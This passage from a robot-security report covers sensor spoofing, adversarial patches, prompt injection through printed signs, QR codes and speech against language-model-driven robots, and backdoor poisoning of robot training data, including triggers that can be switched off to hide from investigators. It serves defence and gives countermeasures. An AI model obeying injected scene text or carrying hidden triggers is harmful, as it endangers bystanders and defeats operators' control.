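Makers added these features to stop LiDARs from disturbing one another, and can strengthen them only so far. More complicated patterns either need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, or reduce the sensor's range. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes attacks that use electromagnetic interference to disturb a LiDAR's internal circuits. A robot that checks only the laser pulses might not detect this, so the sensor also needs shielding and checks on its internal electronics.

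Europe's Galileo satellite positioning system broadcasts codes that let a suitable receiver check that a navigation message is genuine. These codes don't stop an attacker from recording real signals and rebroadcasting them slightly later, which also produces a false position.

Tracking over time means comparing each reading with the previous ones. A pedestrian who was 6 metres away a moment ago can't have vanished, and a robot whose wheels have turned far enough to travel 1 metre can't have moved 4 metres. This check takes little computation and catches crude attacks, but it can't detect an attack that begins before the pedestrian comes into view, as on Sato and colleagues' test road, because there are no earlier readings of the pedestrian. It can also miss an error that an attacker introduces gradually. If the robot allows a 2% difference between wheel distance and map position to account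 for slipping, an attacker could push it 2 metres off course over 100 metres.

False points that move over time are also more effective against mapping software than a fixed pattern. In tests on three mapping programs, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) found average success rates of 87.2% for moving points and 22.8% for a fixed pattern. A maker that has tested its robot only against a stationary false wall should repeat the test with a moving one.

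Slowing down when sensors disagree is probably the best general response, and Sato and colleagues recommend it. At half the speed, a robot needs roughly a quarter of the braking distance. But anyone who can make the sensors disagree can slow a robot down, or perhaps every robot on a street. Stopping completely may also be wrong in some places, such as halfway across a road or on a staircase, so the maker should decide in advance what the robot does in each place. For example, a delivery robot on a crossing could continue very slowly to the far kerb, as long as one working sensor shows that the way is clear.

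Makers can test much of this without building a laser system. *ATLAS* (2026) offers more than 460,000 LiDAR scans from 195 recorded drives, with simulated injection and removal attacks added. Some of the false objects stay in one place on the road, and others move with the vehicle. The recordings come from cars, so a company whose robot has a LiDAR at knee height would need to add similar simulated attacks to its own recordings.

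### Images and objects that mislead a model

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that a computer has adjusted, over many trial images, until it causes a model to make errors. The camera records the patch correctly, so comparing sensor readings often won't expose it.

VLA models seem particularly exposed because a single network converts the image directly into movement. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that a patch attack markedly reduced task success both in simulation and on real robots.

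The attacker in these tests saw only the beginning of the task and had to design one patch that would work for the rest. When the attacker had the first 40 camera frames, the patch made OpenVLA, a freely available VLA model, fail in 72% to 90% of simulated trials, depending on the type of task. With only 10 frames, the range was 33% to 83%. The attacker also needed information from inside the model to decide where to put the patch. If a maker builds its product on a public model, an attacker can easily get this information by downloading the same model. Designing a patch takes far more equipment than printing it, and the team ran its experiments on a workstation with eight high-end graphics processors.

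Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, removed some of these requirements. Their method produces a patch that resembles an ordinary picture, and it requires only sending images to the model and observing the movements it returns. They report a success rate of 86.0% for patches designed with a simulation-trained model. They also report 79.3% for what they call the physical setting, in which they designed the patch with a model trained on recordings of real robots but scored it in simulation. In a separate test, they printed a patch and used it to control the behaviour of a real Franka arm.

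In the same experiment, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its simulated tasks without a patch and 39.5% with a harmless picture in the same place. Having an unfamiliar object in view therefore raised the failure rate by about 16 percentage points, and children's drawings on a kitchen wall could plausibly have a similar effect. A buyer should ask how often the robot fails around ordinary objects, as well as during an attack.

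Patches designed for one model can also work on another. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a patch made without access to the target model caused a real arm to fail in every test, including three trials with the patch in different positions. Three trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, because a patch that caused failures only 37% of the time would still cause three out of three about one time in 20. The paper also explains that attacks are harder on real arms because path-smoothing software and mechanical redundancy (more freedom of movement than the task needs) can partly compensate for a wrong decision by the model.

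These tests put a patch near an arm that works at a table. A patch in a garden would have to work in changing light and from changing angles, and there is much less evidence that it would. daily.dev's *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* also summarises a separate study of commercial traffic-sign recognition in cars, which suggests caution. Some published attacks succeeded every time against one function of one system, but the results did not carry over to others. One reason was that commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected, so hiding a sign briefly has little effect. This memory could also help an attacker if it stores a false sign.

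The usual defence is adversarial training. Engineers generate patches, add them to the training images and train the model to make the correct movement anyway. This tends to protect against patches like those in the training set, but a different kind may still work. It also takes a lot of computing time and can make the model slightly worse at its normal job. Altering each image before the model processes it, for instance by blurring or compressing it, takes less computing but seems to be a weak defence. Han and colleagues found that their patches still worked after common alterations of this kind.

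Another option is to cover one part of the image at a time and run the model again. If covering one small region completely changes the planned movement, that region may contain a patch, or it may contain the cup that the robot is supposed to pick up. The method is also slow, because the model has to run once on the full image and once for each covered region. With 16 regions, a robot that makes five decisions a second would need 85 runs a second instead of five. It may be more practical to use the method only before risky movements, such as handing a person something hot.

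### Spoken and written instructions

A robot that uses a language model takes in words from the task its owner gives it, the signs and labels its camera reads, and the nearby conversation its microphone picks up. The model processes all of this as text or something close to it and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from other words, which is the weakness that prompt injection exploits.

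In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested how printed signs affected the decisions of a small robotic vehicle, using two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL. They blocked the vehicle's path with a second one, so the correct decision was to stop, and counted how often each model decided to drive on.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the other vehicle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
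| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that the vehicle might collide with something, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. The team varied the lighting, camera angle and sign position, so the study tests ordinary indoor conditions better than many others do. But they scored the models' decisions on photographs taken by the vehicle, so the figures are rates of wrong decisions, not collisions. OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-4o, and their rates could be quite different.

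A sign scribbled on the spot would probably work much less often than a carefully designed one. In a simulated drone landing with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words worked 72.8% of the time when their colours were also optimised, and 25.5% of the time in plain black and white. Signs with poorly chosen words worked only 6.3% of the time. The attacks also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. A filter that looks for suspicious English phrases would miss these signs, and passers-by might miss them too.

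*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studied injection in groups of cooperating robots. The researchers put the injected text directly into the model's list of observations instead of having a camera read it. They call their success rates an upper bound because cameras often misread signs. Anyone comparing attack rates should check whether the attack went through a camera or microphone.

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated prompt injection on a Unitree Go2, the robot dog that was also vulnerable to UniPwn. A Russian-language report by Antipov (2026), *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, describes the tests. The team connected the Go2 to two versions of Gemini Robotics-ER, Google's model for planning robot actions, and used only the robot's standard camera and microphone. Phrases spoken nearby made the robot behave more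 aggressively. A printed QR code contained an instruction to run up to a person and jump, and the robot's behaviour changed markedly after reading it. BT6 did not need a password or a firmware change.

According to Antipov's headline, the robot attacked a person, but the article describes only changes in behaviour and gives no distances or success rates. It is therefore good evidence that such an attack is possible, but readers can learn little from it about how often one would work. BT6 distinguishes three kinds of failure: the robot moves in a way that conflicts with its task or safety rules, it takes commands from the attacker's words instead of from the operator, or it ignores or reinterprets later commands. The last kind is especially worrying because an operator may be unable to correct the robot by talking to it.

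The team also reported that the Go2's firmware contains a skill for attacking people and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. Manufacturers should remove the attack skill from any robot they sell to the public. The command may be useful to technicians, but a language model should not be able to use it.

Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) describes a spoken attack by the Chinese security group Darknavy at GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai. It reports that Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai took over a Unitree humanoid through a flaw in its built-in AI agent, then used it to compromise other robots. According to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*, the demonstrations at the event involved both voice commands and wireless links, so the attack may have spread by radio rather than speech.

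In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at a German hacker congress, the same researchers, Qu, Xu and Xiao, report that prompt injection let them run their own programs with root access on a Unitree robot. CCC's *Skynet Starter Kit*, the programme entry for the talk, adds that they could hijack a robot through flaws in its short-range radio. Neither text mentions GEEKCon, but the voice takeover there probably also used prompt injection.

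A spoken attack that gains root access is much more serious than a misleading sign, because the attacker can keep control after they stop speaking. A robot that obeys a sign will usually behave normally once the sign is gone. The remedy is the same least-privilege rule that applies to Bluetooth set-up. The program that runs the language model should be able to request a few named actions, such as "walk to" or "pick up", but not run system commands. Someone could then still talk the robot into walking to the wrong place, but could not install software on it.

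### Separating the owner's commands from the scene

The most direct defence against prompt injection is to accept tasks only through an authenticated channel, such as the owner's app, and to label everything the robot reads or overhears as information, not as instructions. A language model may still follow an instruction it has been told to ignore, so a separate, ordinary program should also check each action the model proposes against the task.

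A sign on a gate might tell a delivery robot to leave every parcel there, when the dispatcher's order is to deliver one parcel to number 14. If the model proposes releasing all the parcels, the checking program blocks this, because the order allows the robot to release only one parcel, and only within a few metres of number 14. The check works even if the model treats the sign as a genuine order. It fails if the false instruction is within the permitted actions, for example if a thief's sign at number 14 says to leave the parcel behind the hedge. It also fails if someone has falsified the robot's position, so it depends on the sensor checks too.

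Ignoring all text in the scene would be simpler but would make the robot worse at its job. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two cases on a real JetCobot arm. In one, a user asked the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, and a handwritten note warned that the paint was still wet. GPT-4o ignored the note and moved the toy. In the other, a nearby artwork contained words telling the viewer to stop, and the unprotected model refused a reasonable request. The paper's defence, which judges whether text is relevant to the task, handled both cases correctly, but two cases are too few to show how often it would fail.

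A useful rule for makers is that text and speech from strangers may make the robot more careful but never less careful. The robot may obey a wet-paint warning or a shout of "stop", but it may not treat a sign saying that the road is clear as evidence that it is. If a program outside the model had enforced this rule, the signs in Burbano and colleagues' experiment would have had no effect. An attacker could still stop the robot with a false warning, so the robot should call its operator if it has been waiting for more than a minute or so.

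It is reasonable for a home robot to accept spoken commands only from household members. Recognising their voices is not enough, since an attacker can play a recording or imitate a voice with software, so the robot should ask for confirmation in the app before it does anything risky. Burbano and colleagues note that this approach fails in public places, where a robot may have to respond to strangers. For example, a road worker directing traffic around an accident may send a delivery robot onto a part of the road that it would normally avoid. The robot could stop for the worker immediately, but it should get a human operator's approval before following the diversion.

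## Keeping poisoned data and models out of training

Authenticated commands and cross-checked sensors don't help much if the robot's model has already learned the wrong behaviour. Engineers typically download a base model that someone else trained, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of episodes of their own task. An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor by getting a few episodes into the training data.

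### From a public dataset to a working arm

Suppose the delivery company wants its robot's arm to put parcels down behind planters. It uses LeRobot, a free toolkit for training robots from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The work might go like this:

1. Engineers download a base model and some public datasets of similar tasks. Bühler and Schutera put LeRobot's community collection at 481 datasets with 22,900 episodes.
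2. Hired operators record a few hundred episodes with a leader arm, a second arm that they move by hand and that the robot copies.
3. Someone labels each episode with a worded instruction.
4. The engineers fine-tune the model on their own computer or a rented one, and install it on the robots.
5. The robots record new episodes while they work, and the engineers use these in the next round of fine-tuning.

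Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) describes tools that automate much of this. A working robot can record continuously and upload its episodes. When an operator takes over from a robot that is making a mistake, the software marks the correction for the next fine-tuning. Another model can label the videos. These tools save labour, but they also allow data to go from a robot in the street to the training computer without anyone looking at it.

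| Source | Who could alter it | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its publisher, anyone who supplied data for it, or a thief with the publisher's account | Anything the model has learned |
| Public datasets | Any contributor | Images, wording and movements |
| Operators' recordings | The operator, or anyone with access to the storage | Images, wording and movements |
| Recordings from robots in service | Remote operators, or an intruder with root access | Images, wording and movements |
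| Scenes in front of those robots | Customers and passers-by | Only what the robot sees, hears or reads |
| Labels | Human labellers, or anyone who can mislead the labelling model | Wording |
| Fine-tuning | Engineers, a contractor or the owner of the rented computer | The data, the training procedure and the finished model |

A passer-by would probably struggle to plant a backdoor alone, because they can hold up a sign but can't choose the movement the robot records with it. The biggest risk comes from people who can also change the recorded movements. The company should keep all new episodes, including those from its own robots, in a separate store until someone has checked them.

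### Why a backdoor passes ordinary tests

During training, the engineers' software adjusts the model to reduce its errors on all the episodes. If some are poisoned, the total has two parts:

total error = error on clean episodes + error on poisoned episodes

The clean episodes don't contain the trigger, so the model can reduce its error on both the poisoned and the clean episodes by learning the attacker's movement for scenes with the trigger and the correct movement for everything else. An ordinary test uses scenes and instructions without the trigger, so the poisoned model does about as well on it as a clean one.

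Running more tests of the same kind hardly helps. If a trigger word occurs by chance in one delivery note in a million, a company that tests the arm on 1,000 notes has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it.

### Three poisoned episodes on a real arm

Bühler and Schutera's experiment, published in July 2026, is the clearest test of how little poisoned data an attacker needs. They used an SO-101, a cheap table-top arm, and smolVLA, a small open VLA model. An experienced operator recorded 400 episodes, each 15 seconds long, of the arm picking up a Lego brick and placing it on a black square. The researchers trained the model on 320 of these and kept 80 for testing.

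They made each poisoned episode from a clean one, without using a robot, by adding a trigger word to the instruction and replacing the recording with a single frozen camera view and a fixed arm position. They then fine-tuned three models, one with no poisoned episodes, one with one, and one with three. They tested each model in 30 trials without the trigger word and 90 with it, and counted a trial as a success if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

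| Poisoned episodes added to 320 clean ones | Success without the trigger word | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned episodes, the arm went to the fixed position and stayed there. The trigger word worked at the beginning, middle or end of the instruction, although it appeared only at the beginning in the poisoned episodes.

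The 6.7% success rate after one poisoned episode should be compared with 27.8% rather than 50%, because the trigger word also hurt the unpoisoned model, which had presumably never encountered such a word. The effect is still large, at about 6 successes in 90 trials compared with about 25.

The arm also failed differently with one poisoned episode. It still moved much like the human operator, but it no longer placed the brick reliably. An owner would probably mistake this for ordinary clumsiness, especially in an arm that fails half the time anyway.

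The experiment covers only one task, one model and one trigger word, in a tidy laboratory, and the researchers fine-tuned only one model at each level of poisoning. The 50% figures are also rough because each comes from only 30 trials. A true success rate anywhere from about 32% to 68% could plausibly produce that figure, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate loss of performance without the trigger. It is good evidence that three episodes can be enough, though a larger model or dataset might need more.

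### Stopping a task and choosing a new one

The Lego brick attack only stops the robot from doing its job. Other researchers have tried to make a robot do a different task the attacker chose, or have used triggers that are harder to notice.

*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack triggered by the position of a robot arm's joints when a task begins. The attacker changes only the training data and needs no knowledge of the model, but later has to set the arm to that position. The paper gives the example of a maintenance technician doing this during a routine calibration. It reports that the attack succeeded over 90% of the time on an SO-101 arm, across five models and five tasks. It also suggests that the owner of a dataset could plant such a backdoor as a watermark to detect who has trained on it. A company that used the dataset would then have a backdoor in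 its product, even though nobody meant any harm.

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced BackdoorVLA, an attack that makes a robot carry out a complete task of the attacker's choice only when a trigger word and a particular object are both present. In simulation, it worked 58.4% of the time on average across three models, but the rate ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the model and the set of tasks. (For one model, π0-fast, the rate is 43% in the paper's text but 48.2% in its results table. Only the second figure fits the overall average.) On a real Franka arm, the attack worked 50% of the time.

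BackdoorVLA poisoned 4% of the training data. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack with 1% on a different set of target tasks, and its average success at making robots do the attacker's task fell to 15.5%. Even so, the robots failed the task they had been given in 70% to 94% of the trials, depending on the model. Making a robot fail its own task therefore takes much less poisoned data than making it complete the attacker's. The arm nearly always moved towards the attacker's object but often failed to lift it, carry it or put it down properly.

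Huang and colleagues' own attack raised the average to 78.2% with the same 1%. Its trigger is an object. The attacker needs access to the model's internals and control of the fine-tuning, which a dishonest contractor is more likely to have than a stranger who uploads episodes. However, much of the improvement came from using the model to design the object's appearance. In one simulated test, an ordinary object worked 20.4% of the time and a designed one 86.4%. With the designed object and a simpler training method, the rate was still 68.8%. A stranger could perhaps design such an object with a public base model, although the team did not test this.

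Another test of the attack used a real arm, with 2 poisoned episodes for every 200 clean ones. When the trigger was present, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed the requested task in 72 of 80, compared with 32 failures in 80 trials without it.

Some backdoors can be switched off with a phrase. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) tests three designs that use combinations of starting positions, faint image patterns and words as triggers. In two of them, one phrase activates the backdoor and another suppresses it, even while the physical triggers remain. An investigator who recreates the scene of an accident might therefore see the robot behave normally. These two designs worked 63% to 71% of the time, but they required poisoning 20% of the training data, and the researchers scored the model's planned movements on recorded images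 instead of running a robot arm. The third design, which can't be switched off, was less reliable because on one of the two datasets it responded to an incomplete trigger about as often as to the complete one.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor attack on task planners, which are language models that turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps. Several robots may share one large model on a server, each with a small set of extra parameters tuned to its own job. The attack puts the backdoor in those extra parameters, so checking the large model would not reveal it. With 10% of the tuning data poisoned, trigger words produced harmful plans 97% to 100% of the time in seven language models. The paper also reports a demonstration on a real mobile arm with a toy knife and a toy hand, but gives no success rate for the robot.

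| Attack | What the attacker controls | Kind of trigger | Data poisoned | Tested on | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | Training data | Word | 0.9% | Real arm | No task completed |
| State Backdoor | Training data; arm's position before the task | Starting position | 20% in Syeda and Elmahallawy's repeat | Real arm and simulation | Over 90% attack success |
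| BackdoorVLA | Training data | Word and object together | 4% | Simulation and real arm | Attacker's task done: 58.4% simulated, 50% real |
| Huang and colleagues | Data, model and fine-tuning | Object | 1% | Simulation and real arm | Attacker's task done: 78.2% simulated, 57.5% real |
| Backdoors with an off switch | Training data | Starting position and words, with or without an image pattern | 20% | Recorded images; further tests in simulation | Attacker's movement planned: 63–71% |
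| MuTRAP | Tuning data or the tuning itself | Several words | 10% | Language models and simulation; shown on a real robot | Harmful plan: 97–100% |

The percentages in the last column measure different things, so the table can't show which attack is the most dangerous. MuTRAP has the highest figures, but it may be one of the easier attacks to contain, because a planner's steps are readable and a checking program could reject any plan that uses a knife on something other than food. With a VLA model, the maker depends more on clean data and on physical limits to the arm's motion.

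Researchers have demonstrated these attacks on real robots in the laboratory, but the published evidence contains no confirmed poisoning of a deployed robot. The threat therefore belongs in the middle grade of evidence. The lack of confirmed cases is only weakly reassuring, because a model with a backdoor looks normal until the backdoor is triggered, and the result may then look like an ordinary failure.

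### How many episodes to inspect

The simplest defence is for someone to watch the recordings. Suppose a dataset has 323 episodes, of which 3 are poisoned, and an inspector watches n of them, chosen at random. The chance of seeing at least one poisoned episode is

1 − [(323 − n) × (322 − n) × (321 − n)] ÷ (323 × 322 × 321)

A 10% sample seems reasonable at first, but with n = 32 this gives

1 − (291 × 290 × 289) ÷ (323 × 322 × 321) ≈ 27%

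To reach 90%, the inspector has to watch 173 episodes, more than half the dataset. At 15 seconds each, that takes about 43 minutes. Watching all 323 takes about 81 minutes, so there is little reason to sample a dataset this small.

The difficulty of poisoning a larger dataset depends on whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the episodes or a fixed number. Bühler and Schutera don't know which applies to robots. They estimate that 1% of LeRobot's community collection would be about 230 episodes, and they cite research on language models in which 250 poisoned samples were enough to poison models of very different sizes.

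| Poisoned episodes | Total episodes | Inspections for a 90% chance of finding one | Viewing time at 15 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 323 | 173 | 43 minutes |
| 1 | 321 | 289 | 72 minutes |
| 230 | About 22,900 | About 230 | 1 hour |
| 3 | About 22,900 | About 12,300 | 51 hours |

If attackers need to poison a fixed share of the episodes, an hour of viewing is enough to check even the large collection. If three poisoned episodes would still be enough to poison the large collection, checking by hand becomes impractical, and the company has to rely on software or use less public data.

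The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises every poisoned episode they watch. If they notice only half, the chance of finding one among 173 episodes falls from 90% to 61%, and even watching the whole dataset gives only 88%. If the inspector does find one, the company should set aside everything from the same contributor, because a single remaining poisoned episode may still do damage.

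### Screening the data with software

An automatic filter would have caught the poisoned Lego episodes within seconds. For each joint, it calculates

range = highest commanded position − lowest commanded position

and it flags an episode if every joint's range is below, say, 2 degrees. In a clean episode, the arm has to reach for the brick, lift it and carry it to the square, so several joints turn much further than that. In the poisoned episodes, every range is exactly zero. The camera image is also frozen, which gives the filter a second sign to look for. A few honest but useless recordings, such as one in which the operator forgot to start, would probably be flagged too, and the company would be better off without them.

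The same filter would miss the poisoned episodes behind BackdoorVLA and Huang and colleagues' attack. In these episodes, the arm competently picks up an object and puts it down, but the object isn't the one in the instruction. To catch this, a person or a program has to compare the video with the instruction. LeRobot includes a model called Robometer that scores how much progress a video shows on a task described in words, and Hugging Face lists checking dataset quality among the uses of such scores. Robometer could plausibly flag these episodes, but none of the studies here has tested it against poisoned data. An attacker might still get past it with episodes in which the arm does the right task badly, for example by letting go of a parcel slightly too high.

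Two other checks cost very little:

- The software can list every word in the instructions and show which contributors used it. A strange word that appears in only three episodes from one account deserves a look. This won't reveal an everyday word, an object or a starting position.
- It can check that the recorded joint positions change when the arm moves. Syeda and Elmahallawy's poisoned episodes repeat the same false position at every step, so this check should expose them, though a more careful attacker could record a real arm starting from the chosen position.

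### Signed records and limits on contributors

An episode's provenance is the record of who recorded it, on which robot and when, and who has edited it since. The recording software can sign this record together with the images, instruction and movements, much as a maker signs an update. The signature should cover the instruction and movements as well as the images, because Bühler and Schutera's attack reused genuine images.

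A signature can't show that the contributor is honest. A hired operator who deliberately records bad episodes will sign them correctly, as will an intruder who controls the robot during recording. Signatures help more after poisoned data is discovered. If the company has kept a list of the episodes used to train each version of its model, it can find everything from the same source and work out which robots have an affected model. Bühler and Schutera recommend making provenance a priority, but none of the experiments measured how much signed provenance helps.

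A limit on how much each contributor may supply is easier to test against the published results. In a dataset of 320 episodes, a 5% limit allows each contributor 16. An attacker working alone then couldn't supply the 64 episodes needed for a 20% attack, but could still supply the 13 needed for BackdoorVLA's 4% attack or the about 3 needed for a 1% attack. A limit low enough to stop the smallest attacks would allow each contributor less than one episode.

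Limits on how much each contributor can supply are more useful for large public collections. If an attacker needs 230 episodes out of 22,900 and each contributor may supply only 23, the attacker has to use ten accounts. This helps only if the site checks that different accounts belong to different people. Even a 5% limit is awkward for a company that hires operators, because it would need at least 20 of them. A small company could instead have a second person review each operator's recordings.

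### Searching a finished model for triggers

If a company can't inspect the training data, for example because it downloaded a finished model, it can search for inputs that make the model behave strangely. This is fairly easy for words. Engineers add one word at a time to a normal instruction, run the model on recorded images, and look for a large change in the planned movement. If they try 50,000 words on 10 scenes each and the model runs five times a second, the search takes about 28 hours and doesn't need a robot arm. The trigger word in the Lego experiment worked anywhere in the instruction, which suggests that testing each word in one place might be enough.

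However, many harmless words would probably look suspicious, because the unpoisoned model in that experiment also did much worse when the strange word was present. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by testing the same words on a model they trust and looking for those that affect only the suspect model.

Combined triggers are much harder to find. A search that tries one word at a time won't discover BackdoorVLA, which also needs an object in view. Made-up words are also hard to find, because models split them into several fragments, and 50,000 fragments form 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that using many triggers also weakens searches for one word with an unusually strong link to one harmful result. When they chose 10 trigger words by simple rules, harmless words also set off the backdoor up to 71.6% of the time, so random testing would have exposed it quickly.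 With their improved selection method, this fell to 2.5%. They leave defences to future work.

Some detectors watch the robot's behaviour instead. Syeda and Elmahallawy tested several with smolVLA:

- Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding unusual data points, flagged 96% to 98% of the actions from an older backdoor but only 1% to 18% from the two designs with an off switch.
- STRIP, which disturbs an input and looks for a response that hardly changes, missed all three of their designs.
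- A comparison of the range of movements with and without the trigger flagged all three. Replaying the same input and looking for the same bad response caught five of the six combinations of design and dataset.

The last two results came from tests on inputs that already contained the trigger. A company checking a model before sale doesn't know the trigger, so these results are less useful to it. The comparison of movements also failed to detect the attack on OpenVLA, a larger model, in simulation.

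### Retraining on clean data

Engineers who suspect a backdoor might try to remove it by training the same model a little more on clean episodes. Huang and colleagues tested this in simulation, along with compressing or blurring the camera images.

| Treatment | Success on normal tasks | Attacker's task done when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 more training steps on clean data | 94.6% | 77.4% |
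| 5,000 more training steps on clean data | 90.2% | 73.4% |
| Compressing the images | 92.4% | 75.2% |
| Blurring the images | 91.0% | 72.6% |

All four left the attack with at least 84% of its original strength. Part of the reduction probably came from the model getting worse at handling objects generally, since its success on normal tasks also fell. The result was probably poor partly because clean episodes never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it. Guo and colleagues report that their attack also survived image compression and fine-pruning, which removes parts of a network that are hardly active on clean inputs. Bühler and Schutera mention other research in which cleaning up the instructions and adding random noise to the inputs also gave too little protection.

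The more dependable remedy is to discard the suspect model, go back to a base model from before the poisoning, and fine-tune that on checked data. This is possible only if the company has kept old versions and knows which data went into each. If the base model may also be poisoned, the company needs one from another source.

### Loading model files safely

A downloaded model file can also contain ordinary malicious code. Many models are stored with pickle, a Python format that can include instructions for rebuilding the stored objects. A program that opens a pickle file may run any instructions in it, including malicious ones. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* recommends safetensors, a newer format that avoids this danger. LeRobot 0.6.0 saves its trained models as safetensors, and a company can refuse to load models in any other format.

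Using the safetensors format protects the computer that opens the file, but it doesn't remove a backdoor from the model. A backdoor consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model, and the format saves them unchanged.

Pickle also caused a critical flaw in LeRobot itself (CVE-2026-25874), through network messages rather than model files. A robot with a weak processor can have another machine run its model. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* explains that a program on the robot streams its observations to a "policy server", which runs the model and returns the next few movements. NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) reports that, in versions up to 0.5.1, both programs used pickle to unpack messages from a connection with no login and no encryption. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could run their own code on it, and the same fault exposed the program on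 the robot. An attacker on either machine might then replace the model or send false movements, so a company could lose control of the arm even if it had checked every training episode.

The official record, CVE Program's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), credits researcher Valentin Lobstein with finding the flaw and gives it a CVSS score of 9.3. It also includes a CISA assessment from 24 April 2026, which lists a working demonstration but no active attacks.

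It is less clear whether version 0.6.0, released on 7 July, fixes the flaw. Positive Technologies' *Lerobot · Lerobot · CVE-2026-25874* lists the versions before 0.6.0 as affected, which implies that it does. But Hugging Face's release announcement doesn't mention the flaw, and OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), last changed nine days later, still lists the affected versions as "through 0.5.1" and doesn't name a fixed one. A team that uses the policy server should check that its version no longer unpacks network messages with pickle. It should also put the server and the robot on a separate network and require both to present certificates, because an intruder who can connect without logging in could send the arm false movements even if the messages use a safe format.

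## Limiting physical harm after the software has been taken over

A determined attacker may get past every protection described so far, and a company may never find a backdoor in a model it downloaded. A designer should therefore assume that an attacker already controls the robot's main computer, and work out how to prevent injuries using only protections that this computer can't switch off.

### Circuits that can overrule the main computer

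*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) examines the controller of an ABB IRB 140, a factory arm that works in a cage. The researchers gained full control of the controller's main computer over the network. But the controller also contains a panel board, made mostly of relays and simple circuits, which blocks the arm in dangerous conditions. Users can't reprogram this board. The emergency-stop button and the dead-man switch, which an operator has to hold down while steering the arm manually, each have their own wires to the board.

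A safety-rated controller, such as the panel board, is independent if it has its own circuits, sensors and way of cutting power to the motors. A designer can lose this independence without changing the board. For instance, if the board gets the robot's speed from the main computer, an attacker can report a speed of zero while the wheels turn at full speed. Letting the main computer change the safety settings is just as bad.

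Pressing a hard-wired emergency stop button opens an electrical circuit and cuts power to the motors, whatever the software is doing. A broken wire also opens the circuit, so it stops the robot instead of disabling the button. The circuit should then stay open until someone resets it at the robot. Quarta and colleagues point out that some makers had built emergency stops in software or put them on wireless control units, where an attacker could disable or trigger them. If Makris is right that a remote command can release a Yarbo mower's emergency stop, the mower has the same weakness.

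An emergency stop also works only if someone realises that something is wrong. Quarta and colleagues altered the screen of the ABB arm's hand-held control unit to show the arm in manual mode with the motors off, when the arm was in automatic mode with the motors on. A technician who trusted the screen could have walked up to the arm. A lamp wired directly to the motor circuit would have shown that the motors were on.

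Limits on speed, force and working area work without anyone having to press a button. The safety controller compares a measurement with a fixed maximum and stops the robot if the measurement is higher. Each limit has its own weak point:

- A speed limit needs a separate sensor on the wheels or joints.
- A force limit may depend on the weight of the tool. If the safety controller takes that weight from a file that the main computer can edit, an attacker can make the robot push too hard. A slipping clutch or a weaker motor has no setting to change.
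- A limit on the working area depends on knowing where the robot is. An arm can have metal end-stops. A mower that relies on satellite positioning is easier to deceive than one that also detects a buried boundary wire.

A watchdog is a timer that stops the robot unless a valid command or signal arrives within a set time. It helps when the software crashes or someone jams the radio link. It does much less against an attacker who controls the main computer, because they can keep sending valid commands. A designer can also defeat it by accident by having a separate program send the "still running" signal, which then continues after the program that produces the movements has crashed. The program that produces the movements should send the signal itself, and the timer should be in the safety controller.

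Buyers can't easily judge the quality of a safety circuit from outside. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* describes taking apart a UR3, a collaborative arm from Universal Robots, and its older CB-series controller. It concludes that the chip running the safety logic was unsuitable for safety-critical use. That is one researcher's judgement about one generation of controller, but a buyer could still reasonably ask which certificate covers the safety circuit.

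### How far the robot travels before it stops

A robot that stops reliably can still hit someone if it stops too late. The distance it needs is

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

The reaction time runs from the moment a person comes within the sensor's range until the brakes start to work. Suppose the delivery robot drives at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 2 m/s²:

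1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86 m

| Speed | Reaction time | Travel before braking | Travel while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.30 m | 0.56 m | 0.86 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1 s | 1.50 m | 0.56 m | 2.06 m |
| 0.75 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.15 m | 0.14 m | 0.29 m |
| 3 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.60 m | 2.25 m | 2.85 m |

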